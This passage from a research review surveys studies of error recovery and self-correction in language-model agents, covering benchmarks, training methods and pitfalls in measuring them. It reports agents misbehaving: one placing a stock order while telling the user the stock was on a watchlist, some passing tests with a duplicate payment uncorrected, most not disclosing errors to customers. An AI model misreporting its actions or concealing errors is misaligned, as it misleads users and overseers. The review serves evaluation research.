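| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics to logic, code, general questions and science | Accuracy up by 4–30 points | Final answers |
| *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* | Familiar mathematics sets to an entrance exam and university problems | Accuracy up by about 4 points on average | Final answers, with correction measured only on familiar sets |
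| *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* | English to Korean | 14–34 points fewer successful corrections before any extra training | Right answers after seeing a student's wrong solution |
| *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* | RL in Korean, without and with earlier tuning | 2–29% corrected without it, 4–71% with it | Explicit correction of recorded wrong solutions |
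| Nyandwi and colleagues | Different benchmarks, with training data not controlled | Thinking models recover more on three, about equally on two and less on LogiQA2 | Right answers despite a judged failure, including shortcuts and lucky guesses |

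## Recovery from errors by agents that act over many steps

When an agent books a flight, edits a spreadsheet or sends an email, it changes something outside its text, and rewriting the text doesn't reverse the change. To recover from a wrong action, the agent has to work out what it changed, undo that, and then finish the task. Recovery is harder after a delay, because later steps may build on the altered file or record. Errors can therefore grow over a task, as they did for the imitation learners in "Training on recorded mistakes and meeting the model's own".

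*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that switches on data roaming for the wrong phone line. The tool did what the agent asked, so it returns a success message and the agent gets no warning. To recover, the agent has to notice that it chose the wrong line, switch roaming off there, handle the customer's actual request, and tell the customer what happened. When told which action was wrong, GPT-6.1-sol fixed the error and reported it in 14 calls. With a repair plan that required asking the customer first, it took 18 calls.

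Some actions can't be undone exactly. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order for one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it. Dokme and colleagues class this error as impossible to fix because they require the order book to match its original state. Many users would probably accept a cancelled order and an honest explanation. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) instead counts a state as restored if the same later actions lead to the same outcomes.

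### Correcting an error and recovering completely

Dokme and colleagues collected natural errors by having ten open-weight models attempt tasks in three simulated environments. The agent serves a simulated customer in τ²-bench, carries out a series of scripted requests in BFCL, and works in a person's apps in AppWorld. A program flagged changes that departed from the reference solution, and further checks removed doubtful cases.

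Each of the 129 checkpoints stores the conversation and the state of the environment just after an error. Any model can resume from a checkpoint, so different models can face the same error. In most runs, the model continues from a history that another model wrote.

An error is corrected if its effect is gone at the end of the run. Complete recovery also requires the agent to finish the task without damaging protected data. If the task involves a customer, the agent must meet the customer's goal, follow company policy, admit the error and make no false claims.

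The table shows results for 12 models with four levels of help. GPT-6.1-sol, the best of them, ran only on τ²-bench and BFCL.

| Help given | Corrected, all models | Complete recovery, all models | Corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Complete recovery, GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 21% | 16% |
| Notice that an earlier action was wrong | 2.3% | 1.9% | 21% | 15% |
| Which action was wrong | 2.3% | 1.7% | 27% | 16% |
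| Repair plan | 10.5% | 5.0% | 43% | 27% |

Knowing which action was wrong hardly helped most models. It had helped PaLM 2 in the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, but the researchers deleted the wrong step before PaLM 2 continued. Here the agent has to undo the wrong action itself.

Agents often left the task unfinished even after correcting an error. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in τ²-bench, but it did not meet the customer's goal in any of those ten cases.

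These rates include 15 errors that nobody could have fixed and 57 for which the researchers couldn't establish whether a fix existed. On the 37 checkpoints in τ²-bench and BFCL with a proven fix, GPT-6.1-sol with a plan recovered completely 54% of the time.

Task difficulty also matters. Dokme and colleagues compared several conditions on 18 of the BFCL checkpoints, with 180 runs per condition. The open-weight models completed the task in 64 runs when they started from scratch, in 27 when they inherited an error along with a repair plan, and in 83 when the test software had already corrected the error. So the models would have failed many of these tasks even without an error to repair, but having to repair one themselves made them fail much more often. In 20 of the 180 runs that started with the error corrected, the agent undid the correction at least once.

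### Passing the task with the error still in place

A benchmark that checks only whether an agent finished its task can miss errors the agent left uncorrected. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests left the original error in place. In some of these, the user had still paid twice for the same thing. On τ²-bench, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 17 or 18 of 38 tasks in each condition without a plan, but corrected none of the errors.

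The 40 cases may include some harmless departures from the reference solution. Of the 129 errors, 102 were identified by the automatic screen and a scan by an AI model but not reviewed individually. But a duplicate payment is clearly an error, and the tests did not detect it.

The agent may not tell the user about the error either. On the τ²-bench checkpoints with a proven fix, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan. No other model did so in more than 6%, even when it had been told that there was an error.

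### Training on failures from several agents

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recover from errors in computer use, where an agent operates desktop applications through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and sometimes the command line. They combined short office and household tasks into 477 longer workflows and had six agents attempt them. Because they knew the correct value at every step, they could trace each failure to the action that caused it.

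Most of these errors were bad decisions or misreadings, not misplaced clicks. In one case, EvoCUA-32B counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten and ordered nine trophies. The errors became obvious a median of 17 steps after the agent made them.

To build training data, Hu and colleagues cut off each failed run at up to six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the error. The model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then continued from each cut with a hint about what had gone wrong. It had up to eight attempts at each of three levels of hint, and if all of these failed, a teacher model had one attempt. Hu and colleagues kept the first continuation that completed the task, then removed the hint. This gave them 8,577 recovery trajectories averaging 60 steps.

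They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on these trajectories with the loss

L = −E[log πθ(r* | l, H)],

where l is the instruction, H is the history that contains the error, and r* is the successful continuation. As with masking, the model sees the error without learning to produce it. They call the trained model ReRail-35B-A3B.

The hints address the problem that a model can't learn from its own successful repairs if it rarely makes any. *Bench2Robust* (2026) takes a similar approach in RL, telling the model which tool failures are recoverable and which other tools to try. "Training and testing self-correction for unfamiliar errors" covers Fission-GRPO, another RL method for tool errors.

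### Results on other agents' failures

In the test, agents took over failed runs from workflows outside the training set, with no warning that something was wrong. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts completed the task. Each pair of columns compares ReRail with the agent that made the errors.

| Steps since the error | Qwen3.5's failures: Qwen3.5 | ReRail | Kimi-K3's failures: Kimi-K3 | ReRail | EvoCUA's failures: EvoCUA | ReRail |
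|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 6.1 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.1 | 15.2 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 |

When ReRail took over soon after the error, it did better than each of the three agents did on its own failures. This is impressive for Kimi-K3's failures, because Kimi-K3 completes 66.9% of the original short tasks from a clean start and ReRail completes only 24.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that the learned recovery behaviour transfers across sources of failure.

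This result is the strongest of its kind among the studies covered here, but one of its three weaknesses is that Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA may not have been new sources of failures. The procedure runs the same set of agents on training and test workflows, so the training data probably included other failures by both agents.

Hu and colleagues also don't report how the untrained Qwen model did on failures by Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA, so the comparison lacks a baseline. Kimi-K3 has already gone wrong in every test case, which puts it at a disadvantage against any other agent. Part of ReRail's lead could come from this selection.

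Finally, the lead over Kimi-K3 is based on few cases. The paper's compute figures imply that only 175 of the 2,250 test cases came from Kimi-K3. If these are spread over the six takeover points in the same proportions as the whole set, the lead is only one or two cases in each of the first three rows. The result for EvoCUA is more reliable, with 613 cases and a lead of about ten cases at the first takeover point.

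ReRail's advantage mostly shrinks or disappears when it takes over later. One likely reason is that the agents see only the last 20 screenshots, so 25 steps after the error they can no longer see where it happened. The cases also change from row to row, because many failed runs end or reveal their error before the later takeover points. It is therefore unclear from the table how much of the decline comes from the delay itself. For EvoCUA's failures at 25 steps, ReRail is behind according to the paper's text but ahead in its table.

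### Noticing more and repairing little more

The training helped the model notice errors much more than repair them. On Qwen3.5's failures, averaged over the six takeover points, the model noticed 35.2% of errors after training, up from 19.9%, but completed only 1.9% of tasks, up from 0.2%. Even at 25 steps, ReRail noticed 29.0% of errors, up from 15.6% before training, but it completed no tasks. Every test case contains an error, so some of the increase in noticed errors could come from a greater tendency to doubt earlier work in general.

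Noticing an error also did little to help the six untrained agents recover from it. On average, they passed a check of the final result in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed the error and 12.2% of the runs where they didn't. (This check must be more lenient than the one used for the table above, because GPT 5.5 passed it in over 31% of single runs but completed at most 25.5% of cases within three attempts.) Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

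An agent can complete a task without cleaning up earlier errors. In one failure, Qwen3.5 created five events in the wrong calendar application. An agent that took over could add them to the right application and never delete the originals. Dokme and colleagues score repair of the error separately from completion of the task, but Hu and colleagues don't.

### Recovery trajectories against successful ones

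Fine-tuning on any long, successful run might make a model better at these workflows. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained the same model on an equal number of tokens from successful runs of the training workflows. The partial score in the table is the weighted share of a task's requirements that the agent met. MyPCBench contains the short tasks that the workflows were built from, and Odysseys contains tasks on live websites. Agents start both from a clean state.

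| Training data | Errors noticed | Partial score after an error | Completed after an error | MyPCBench | Odysseys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery trajectories | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on successful runs produced about half of the improvement in the partial score but only a quarter of the improvement in noticing errors. So the agents learned something from the recovery trajectories that they didn't learn from successful runs.

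The takeovers also differ from the control in that each one starts in the middle of a task, with a long history to read. Training on takeovers from correct histories would show how much of the benefit comes from practice at resuming work and how much from practice at repairing errors.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. Training on successful runs that included failures and repairs gave better results than training on error-free runs, and masking the incorrect actions improved results further.

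### A parallel from robot control

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that control a simulated robot arm. It started them from states in which such models had already failed, for example by knocking over an object or missing a grasp. Success rates were more than 50% lower from these states than from the standard starting positions. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97% of tasks from the standard positions and 23% from the failure states, averaged over four sets of tasks.

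Much of this drop may come from harder starting points, since the robot often has to put an object back before it can continue. The researchers also forced the gripper shut at the start of half the trials, which made the test less natural than its source.

Liu and colleagues' training experiment bears more directly on transfer. Adding human demonstrations of recovery to the training data raised GR00T N1.5's success rate after a failure from 17.8% to 21.2%, but raised its success rate on ordinary tasks only from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT improved slightly after failures and got slightly worse on ordinary tasks, where it had almost no room to improve. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning to act from a given failure state doesn't make a model reliably recover from errors that arise during its own run. GR00T's results support this better than OpenVLA-OFT's, because GR00T still failed more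 than one in eight ordinary tasks and so had room to improve.

### Which shifts trained recovery has survived

ReRail recovered more often than its base model in workflows it hadn't trained on, but those workflows differed only modestly from the training ones. Hu and colleagues built all 477 workflows from 135 short tasks, typically combining three, so each short task should appear in about ten workflows. Nearly every test workflow therefore probably shares short tasks with the training set. Both sets also use the same 17 applications and the same fictional person's files.

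Odysseys did include new applications, and ReRail's task completion rate there was 10.8 points higher than the base model's. But nobody tested the agents there by starting them after an error, or counted how many errors they repaired. As with S2R outside mathematics, the result shows that the gain in task completion transferred, but not whether recovery did.

The tests also leave out the errors that ReRail makes. The failures labelled as Qwen3.5's came from the model before training, like the "fixed" first attempts in Kumar and colleagues' experiment. ReRail's better results from a clean start could come from better first attempts, better correction of its new errors, or both. A direct test would have ReRail and its base model resume from ReRail's own failures, in applications that neither had trained on. A test on failures by an agent that contributed nothing to the training data would show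 whether recovery transfers to errors from a new source.

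## Training and testing self-correction for unfamiliar errors

A model's errors change during training, so developers can either keep collecting new ones or choose a method that depends less on where the errors came from. Either way, they need tests that distinguish better self-correction from better first answers.

### Collecting errors as the model trains

After a tool rejects a call, small models often send the same invalid call again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to recover from such errors. Their method extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an RL algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each problem and scores each one against the rest:

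A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε).

Here R is the attempt's reward, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and A sets how strongly training encourages or discourages the attempt. If one attempt in eight earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful one gets an A of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training on a failed attempt also doesn't teach the model how to recover, because the update only makes the bad call less likely.

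Fission-GRPO turns failed calls into new training problems:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each request, followed by an ordinary GRPO update.
2. A program picks out every call that is malformed or doesn't fully match the reference call, and attaches an error message to it.
3. The failed calls go into a store that releases the newest first, so that the model practises on errors it has made recently.
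4. The model makes a group of new attempts that continue from each failed call and its message, followed by another GRPO update.

Fixed rules produce the error messages for malformed calls, and an error simulator produces them for other wrong calls. The simulator is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on about 2,000 messages written by Claude Sonnet 4. It is given the correct call, so its messages could reveal the answer. Human annotators judged that 96 of 100 messages did not. But one message that Zhang and colleagues give as an example of not revealing the answer, "parameter status expects value OPEN", states the value the model has to enter. Real tools sometimes return messages like this too, but such messages make the repair easy.

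The table shows accuracy on the multi-turn part of BFCL, the tool-use benchmark that Dokme and colleagues also used. In the generic version, the model gets the same message after every error, a notice that the call failed with a request to check it.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fission-GRPO, generic message | Fission-GRPO, simulated messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.8 | 17.1 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
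| Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 46.8 |

The generic message accounts for only a fifth to a third of the gain over GRPO, so most of the gain depends on informative messages. For the largest model, Zhang and colleagues also measured recovery from errors separately from success without errors. Among runs with at least one failed call, the success rate rose by 5.7 points compared with GRPO, while the share of runs that succeeded without any error rose by 1.75 points.

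The same model also beat its GRPO counterpart in all five domains of TAU-Bench and its successor τ²-bench, by 2.5 to 12.2 points, although another variant of GRPO did better in two of them. The tools in these benchmarks differ substantially from BFCL's, so this is some evidence of transfer. But the scores measure task completion, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from recovery.

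The method needs the simulator, extra updates, and a reference call for every training request. The best 8-billion-parameter model took 432 updates, 234 of them ordinary. Extra training alone doesn't explain its lead, because GRPO with 432 updates scored only 41.8.

It is less clear that fresh errors were the reason. Results got worse when corrective updates were rare, but the model then also had less practice at recovery. A better test would keep the number of corrective updates the same but use a fixed set of old errors. In the closest existing test, SCoRe was run without first attempts generated during training, and it lost nearly all its improvement between attempts.

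Fission-GRPO also trains a model to respond to errors that something else has detected. Every wrong call produces an error message during training, but in use, a valid call with the wrong content often returns a success message, as when the customer-service agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line. The training doesn't teach the model to doubt a call that appeared to work.

### Explaining what was wrong

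An error message may show which parameter is wrong but not why. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller explanations help. They had agents attempt customer-service tasks from τ²-bench and shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated online store. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed each action and wrote a critique and a corrected action for each mistake. As in DAgger, the expert's corrections apply to situations the agents themselves had reached.

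The training text keeps the mistake in the context, followed by a message that the action was wrong. The agent learns to write a critique and then the corrected action. Across four models and both environments, this raised task success by an average of 8.4 points over training on the corrected actions alone. The smallest model completed 24.5% of the customer-service tasks before training, 35.9% after training on corrected actions, and 46.6% after training on both critiques and corrected actions. Training on critiques alone also worked better than training on corrected actions alone in all eight comparisons.

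The method depends on an expert with access to the answers. Zeng and colleagues gave their expert the reference actions and grading criteria, and success fell by an average of 7.5 points when they withheld these. Because of the inserted message, the agent also doesn't have to notice its own mistake. The test measured task success from a clean start, so the critiques may have taught agents to avoid errors more than to correct them.

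### Putting wrong answers in the context

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions, which come with ready-made wrong answers, to train models to resist misleading conversations. They use "pigeonholing" to mean a model's tendency to settle on an answer already in the conversation, whether it came from a user or from the model's own earlier turns.

The first tests measured the problem in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, average accuracy fell by 37% when earlier turns contained a wrong answer and by 39% when the user suggested one. On programming problems that each model had previously failed, average accuracy fell by 36% after five turns with a wrong program and by 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user.

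Repetition made this worse. Three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters lost 10–42% of their accuracy after one incorrect turn and 24–62% after five. On GPQA, after ten repetitions of the same wrong option, seven open models chose that option in 75–99% of their wrong answers, compared with the 33% expected if their mistakes had been spread evenly over the three wrong options. Nam and colleagues picked the repeated option at random, so it often wasn't one the model would have chosen itself. A model's initial accuracy on a problem was a poor predictor of whether it would resist the wrong answer.

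The researchers trained models to resist wrong answers by putting wrong answers in the prompts and using RL that rewarded only a correct final answer. For comparison, they ran the same RL without the wrong answers. They trained on ARC, a set of school science questions, and separately on questions about what people think and feel. The table shows accuracy on benchmarks that the models had not trained on, with a wrong answer in each of three earlier turns.

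| Unseen benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary RL | With errors | gemma-2-2b, ordinary RL | With errors | Qwen3-4B, ordinary RL | With errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 15.6 | 16.9 | 11.4 | 17.0 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 19.2 | 22.2 | 4.0 | 33.8 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.8 | 62.2 | 45.5 | 61.8 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| MotiveBench (people's motives) | 34.6 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 57.1 | 42.5 | 62.1 |

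Resistance clearly transferred to new questions about social situations and motives, but less consistently to knowledge and science questions, where Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three models, hardly changed.

Nam and colleagues report average relative gains over ordinary RL of 43% with earlier wrong turns and 60% with a user's wrong suggestion, across familiar and unseen benchmarks. Averaging their published scores reproduces the 60% but gives 38% instead of 43%. Relative gains look large when the baseline is very low. With a wrong suggestion from the user, Qwen2.5-3B scored 71.6% on ARC before training, 14.4% after ordinary RL and 91.5% after RL with errors. The last score is 77 percentage points higher than after ordinary RL, but only 20 points higher than before training.

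A model could also improve these scores by learning never to repeat the suggested answer, since that answer was wrong in every test prompt. With four options, this rule alone raises the success rate of guessing from 25% to 33%, close to gemma's 33.8% on GPQA. A model that followed the rule would also reject correct suggestions, so the test needs prompts in which the suggested answer is right.

The training is easy to set up because it needs only questions with known answers. But Nam and colleagues caution that it preserves the ability a model already has and doesn't necessarily improve correction over several attempts. If a model gets a problem wrong by itself, it may lack the ability that the training would preserve.

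### Why artificial errors may help more under RL

Wu and colleagues also used artificial errors, but what models learned by imitating scripted repairs largely failed to carry over to natural errors. One difference from RL on final answers is that supervised training scripts both the error and the repair, and rewards the model for matching the script word for word. The model can do well by learning which lines look out of place and what to write after them. In RL, the model writes everything after the scripted error itself and is rewarded for reaching the right answer by any route.

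This is like placing the kart at the edge of the track and letting the learner drive it back, instead of showing it a recording of the expert doing so. The starting point is artificial, but the learner soon faces situations that its own actions create. RL can also reward a model for ignoring the wrong answer and solving the problem from scratch, which doesn't require finding the error.

This explanation is conjecture. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Wu and colleagues changed the source of the errors between training and testing, while Nam and colleagues changed the questions and kept inserting wrong answers. Nam and colleagues' method might also have failed Wu and colleagues' test. Nam and colleagues also got relative gains of 34–35% by adding errors to DPO (direct preference optimisation), the kind of preference training that Step-DPO uses, so RL may not be essential.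 Settling the matter would require training the same model on the same injected errors in both ways and testing it on its own mistakes.

### Learning from explored attempts

In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let a model work on each problem repeatedly, then trained it on what it had found. They call the method LEAF, for "Learning from Earlier Attempts and Feedback". At each step, the model is given its last answer and feedback on it, then tries again. The feedback shows which tests failed in programming, but only whether the answer was right in mathematics. Every fifth step instead starts afresh, so that the model doesn't keep refining a bad approach.

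The table shows the model's results on the step after a wrong answer, before any training. The "repeated" columns give the share of cases in which the model made the same error again, and the "fixed" columns give the share in which its next answer was right. Even without feedback, the model saw its last answer and an instruction to check it.

| Model and task | Repeated, with feedback | Repeated, without | Fixed, with feedback | Fixed, without |
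|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 52.5% | 65.0% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, harder programming (LiveCodeBench) | 38.3% | 67.6% | 16.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, short programs (MBPP+) | 36.5% | 79.2% | 54.6% | 16.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 41.1% | 52.8% | 40.1% | 31.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B, harder programming (LiveCodeBench) | 24.1% | 43.4% | 23.6% | 15.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B, short programs (MBPP+) | 22.8% | 68.5% | 64.7% | 25.8% |

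Without feedback, the models repeated the same error in 43–79% of cases. In mathematics, seeing the wrong answer was part of the problem. When Chen and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that an attempt had failed but hid the attempt, it got the next answer right in 53.0% of cases, but only 30.9% when it could see the attempt. For Olmo, the figures were 53.8% and 44.0%. In programming, seeing the failed program made no clear difference for Qwen but helped Olmo, perhaps because test results are more useful alongside the program they refer to.

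Both rates start from wrong answers, so they don't show how many right answers the model changed to wrong ones. The net effect was positive. Across four benchmarks, the share of right answers over all steps was 68.0% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 63.0% for independent attempts. For Olmo, the shares were 69.2% and 61.7%.

Training then moves what the model found into its parameters. The model writes an answer y to the problem x without help. A second copy, the teacher, reads the same answer after a context c, which contains an earlier attempt and once led to a right answer. At each token i, training reduces

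KL(πθ(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ πθ(· | c, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)),

the same measure of difference that SCoRe uses for its penalties. The model thus learns to predict each token as it would if it had seen the useful context, and it learns this on text it wrote itself.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues had the original model rewrite the right answers as clean solutions, then trained it to imitate them. The table shows accuracy on new problems, where the model sees no earlier attempts. The overall figures also cover programming and science.

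| Training | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, overall | Olmo-3-7B, mathematics | Olmo-3-7B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 59.4 | 89.1 | 59.9 |
| GRPO | 86.5 | 63.1 | 89.3 | 60.4 |
| Imitating rewritten solutions | 76.9 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 58.2 |
| LEAF | 91.9 | 64.7 | 90.6 | 63.0 |

Imitating right answers made both models worse at mathematics. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model wrote these solutions in a context it doesn't have at test time, so copying them pulls it away from its own way of writing. That would be another drawback of training on text the model wouldn't have produced by itself, but they didn't test this explanation separately. Answer length is a possible alternative explanation, since answers became 7% shorter on average after imitation and 60% longer after LEAF.

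LEAF requires a checker and up to 20 graded answers per training problem, yet it took about 30% less computation than GRPO. The trained model gives longer answers, which take more computation each time someone uses it. LEAF's gains are in the accuracy of first answers. Some may come from the model catching errors partway through a solution, but the accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens.

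### What an outside checker adds

The results in LEAF give a rough idea of how much a checker helps. Feedback that gave only a verdict raised the share of fixed answers in mathematics by 9–10 points, while test results raised it by 38–39 points for short programs. The tasks differ, so the type of feedback may not explain the whole gap. But a failed test, unlike a verdict alone, gives the model an input on which the program fails, which helps it find the error.

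In formal mathematics, a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant. Tests have a similar limit, because a program can pass all the visible tests and fail others. Chen and colleagues therefore hid some tests and counted a program as correct only if it passed those too.

For open-ended science questions, the untrained model served as the judge and was given a reference answer. A fallible judge is more likely to accept at least one wrong answer as the number of attempts grows. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers, independently each time, then a model that gives 24 wrong answers has a 71% chance of having at least one accepted. With LEAF, Olmo had at least one answer accepted on 98% of the science questions, though only 76% of all its answers were accepted. Some of that difference may come from the judge's mistakes.

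Many tasks have no ready checker. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) describes a company whose daily revenue shows as $124 million instead of $127 million because an exchange rate wasn't updated, yet every program runs without an error message. Similarly, nothing signals that a sentence in a summary or a piece of advice is wrong. Developers can still train models on such tasks by planting faults themselves, because they then know the right answer. However, the models may not recognise faults that nobody planted.

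### Testing one change at a time

A test for unfamiliar errors should change the source, the type and the subject separately. Suppose that a model trained on a program's calculation errors in algebra. Developers could then test it on five sets:

| Test set | Who made the error | Type of error | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The program | Calculation | Algebra |
| New source | The trained model | Calculation | Algebra |
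| New type | The program | Misread condition | Algebra |
| New subject | The program | Calculation | Chemistry |
| All new | The trained model | Misread condition | Chemistry |

If correction works on the familiar set but fails on the "new subject" set, the change of subject is the likely cause. Testing only the first and last sets would not show which change caused the failure.

The effect of an error's source, whether it was planted or made by the model, is the hardest to isolate because planted errors tend to occur on easier problems. Developers can correct for this by having the model attempt each problem several times from scratch, then comparing the two kinds of error on problems it solves equally often.

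For each error, researchers can follow Wu and colleagues in cutting the solution off just after the first wrong step. They should record how often the model recognizes the error, how often it corrects it, and how often it reaches the right answer. To measure false alarms, they can cut off some correct solutions at similar points and record how often the model reports an error. Comparing the model's first and last answers on a normal mix of problems shows how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

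Two comparisons show whether correction training caused an improvement. One is with a control model trained on the same problems and the same amount of text, but with clean solutions. The other is with a fresh attempt at each failed problem, made without showing the model its error. If fresh attempts succeed as often as corrections, seeing the error didn't help. LEAF's results in mathematics show that this can happen, since both models did better when they couldn't see their last answer.

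### An example in which accuracy misleads

Suppose developers test three versions of a model on 200 problems in a new subject: the original, a control trained on clean solutions, and a version trained on correction traces. The results below are invented.

| | Before training | Clean solutions | Correction traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first attempt | 104 | 124 | 124 |
| Wrong turned right | 6 | 5 | 9 |
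| Right turned wrong | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| **Right in the end** | **100** | **124** | **128** |
| Wrong answers flagged | 24 of 96 | 19 of 76 | 57 of 76 |
| Right answers flagged | 14 of 104 | 10 of 124 | 45 of 124 |
| Failed problems solved by a fresh attempt | 8 of 96 | 9 of 76 | 11 of 76 |

Accuracy rose from 50% to 64% after training on correction traces, but the control reached 62% without seeing any corrections. The model trained on correction traces solved four more problems than the control, all through additional repairs. Without the control, researchers could have attributed the whole increase to self-correction transferring to the new subject.

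Even those four are doubtful. Nine repairs out of 76 is a correction rate of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 21%, which includes the control's 7%. The model also solved 11 of the same 76 problems when it started again without seeing its first answer, which shows that it gained nothing from looking at its mistake. Users couldn't apply this method as it stands, because they don't know which answers to discard.

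The clearest change is that the model now flags 75% of its wrong answers, up from 25%, but it also flags 36% of its right ones, up from 13%. It flags more answers overall and is only somewhat better at telling right from wrong. The false alarms do little harm in this example because the model usually checks its answer and keeps it. They could be harmful in an agent that undoes the actions it flags.

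### Test questions in the training data

None of these measurements help if the test questions are also in the training data. In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, Kishore (2026) trained a small module that adjusts the output probabilities of Gemma 4 E2B while the model stays frozen. The module corrects 53.3% of the model's errors on a 60-question exam, according to the abstract, but all 60 questions appear word for word in the training data.

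A reworded version of the exam doesn't solve the problem, because it mostly adds phrases such as "Can you answer:" to the same questions. By one measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, the median reworded question scored 0.97 against the original. Even so, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 43.3%. Kishore says all this in the body of the paper, along with the fact that neither version tests generalisation, but the abstract doesn't mention it.

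The 53.3% is the share of all questions answered correctly, 32 out of 60, so it isn't a correction rate either. The frozen model already got seven right. The module therefore gained 25 answers, or 47% of the 53 questions the frozen model had got wrong.

Searching for exact matches would have caught the original exam but not the reworded one. Developers should also look for near-duplicates, for instance by measuring how similar each test question is to its closest match in the training data. When a program generates the problems, keeping whole templates out of training is safer, since two problems that differ only in their numbers may need the same correction.

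The paper also shows why a test should include tasks unrelated to the training. A model fine-tuned with LoRA on the same data scored 83.3% on the exam, far higher than with the module. But its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.5% to 32.0%, while the module left MMLU accuracy unchanged.

### Right answers without evidence

An agent can also name the right error without having found it. *DataTrace* tests agents on tracing a wrong figure in a database back to its cause. Most of the faults come from a program that plants 21 kinds of fault in working systems. Kwok and colleagues took the others from real repairs in public code, keeping repairs where the problem appeared before the repair and disappeared after it. The same method could supply real errors for a test of self-correction, and results on planted and real faults should be reported separately.

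The benchmark records which tables, logs and other objects the agent inspected. A correct diagnosis counts as unsupported if the agent inspected fewer than half of the objects that link the cause to the symptom. In the exchange-rate example, two agents name the same cause, but one traces the figure back through the payments data, while the other guesses after reading only the final figure and a log. Seven commercial models found the correct cause in 48% of cases on average, and an average of 18% of each model's correct diagnoses were unsupported.

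Kwok and colleagues also used this measure to choose training examples. On held-out tasks, accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct answers supported by evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. The agent therefore gave a correct, supported diagnosis on 35% of tasks, up from 24%, which is a larger gain than the one in accuracy alone. The measure is imperfect because an agent can open a table without using its contents, and the grader accepts only one path of evidence for each fault. The equivalent check for a model that corrects its own reasoning is whether the step it flags is the one that is wrong.
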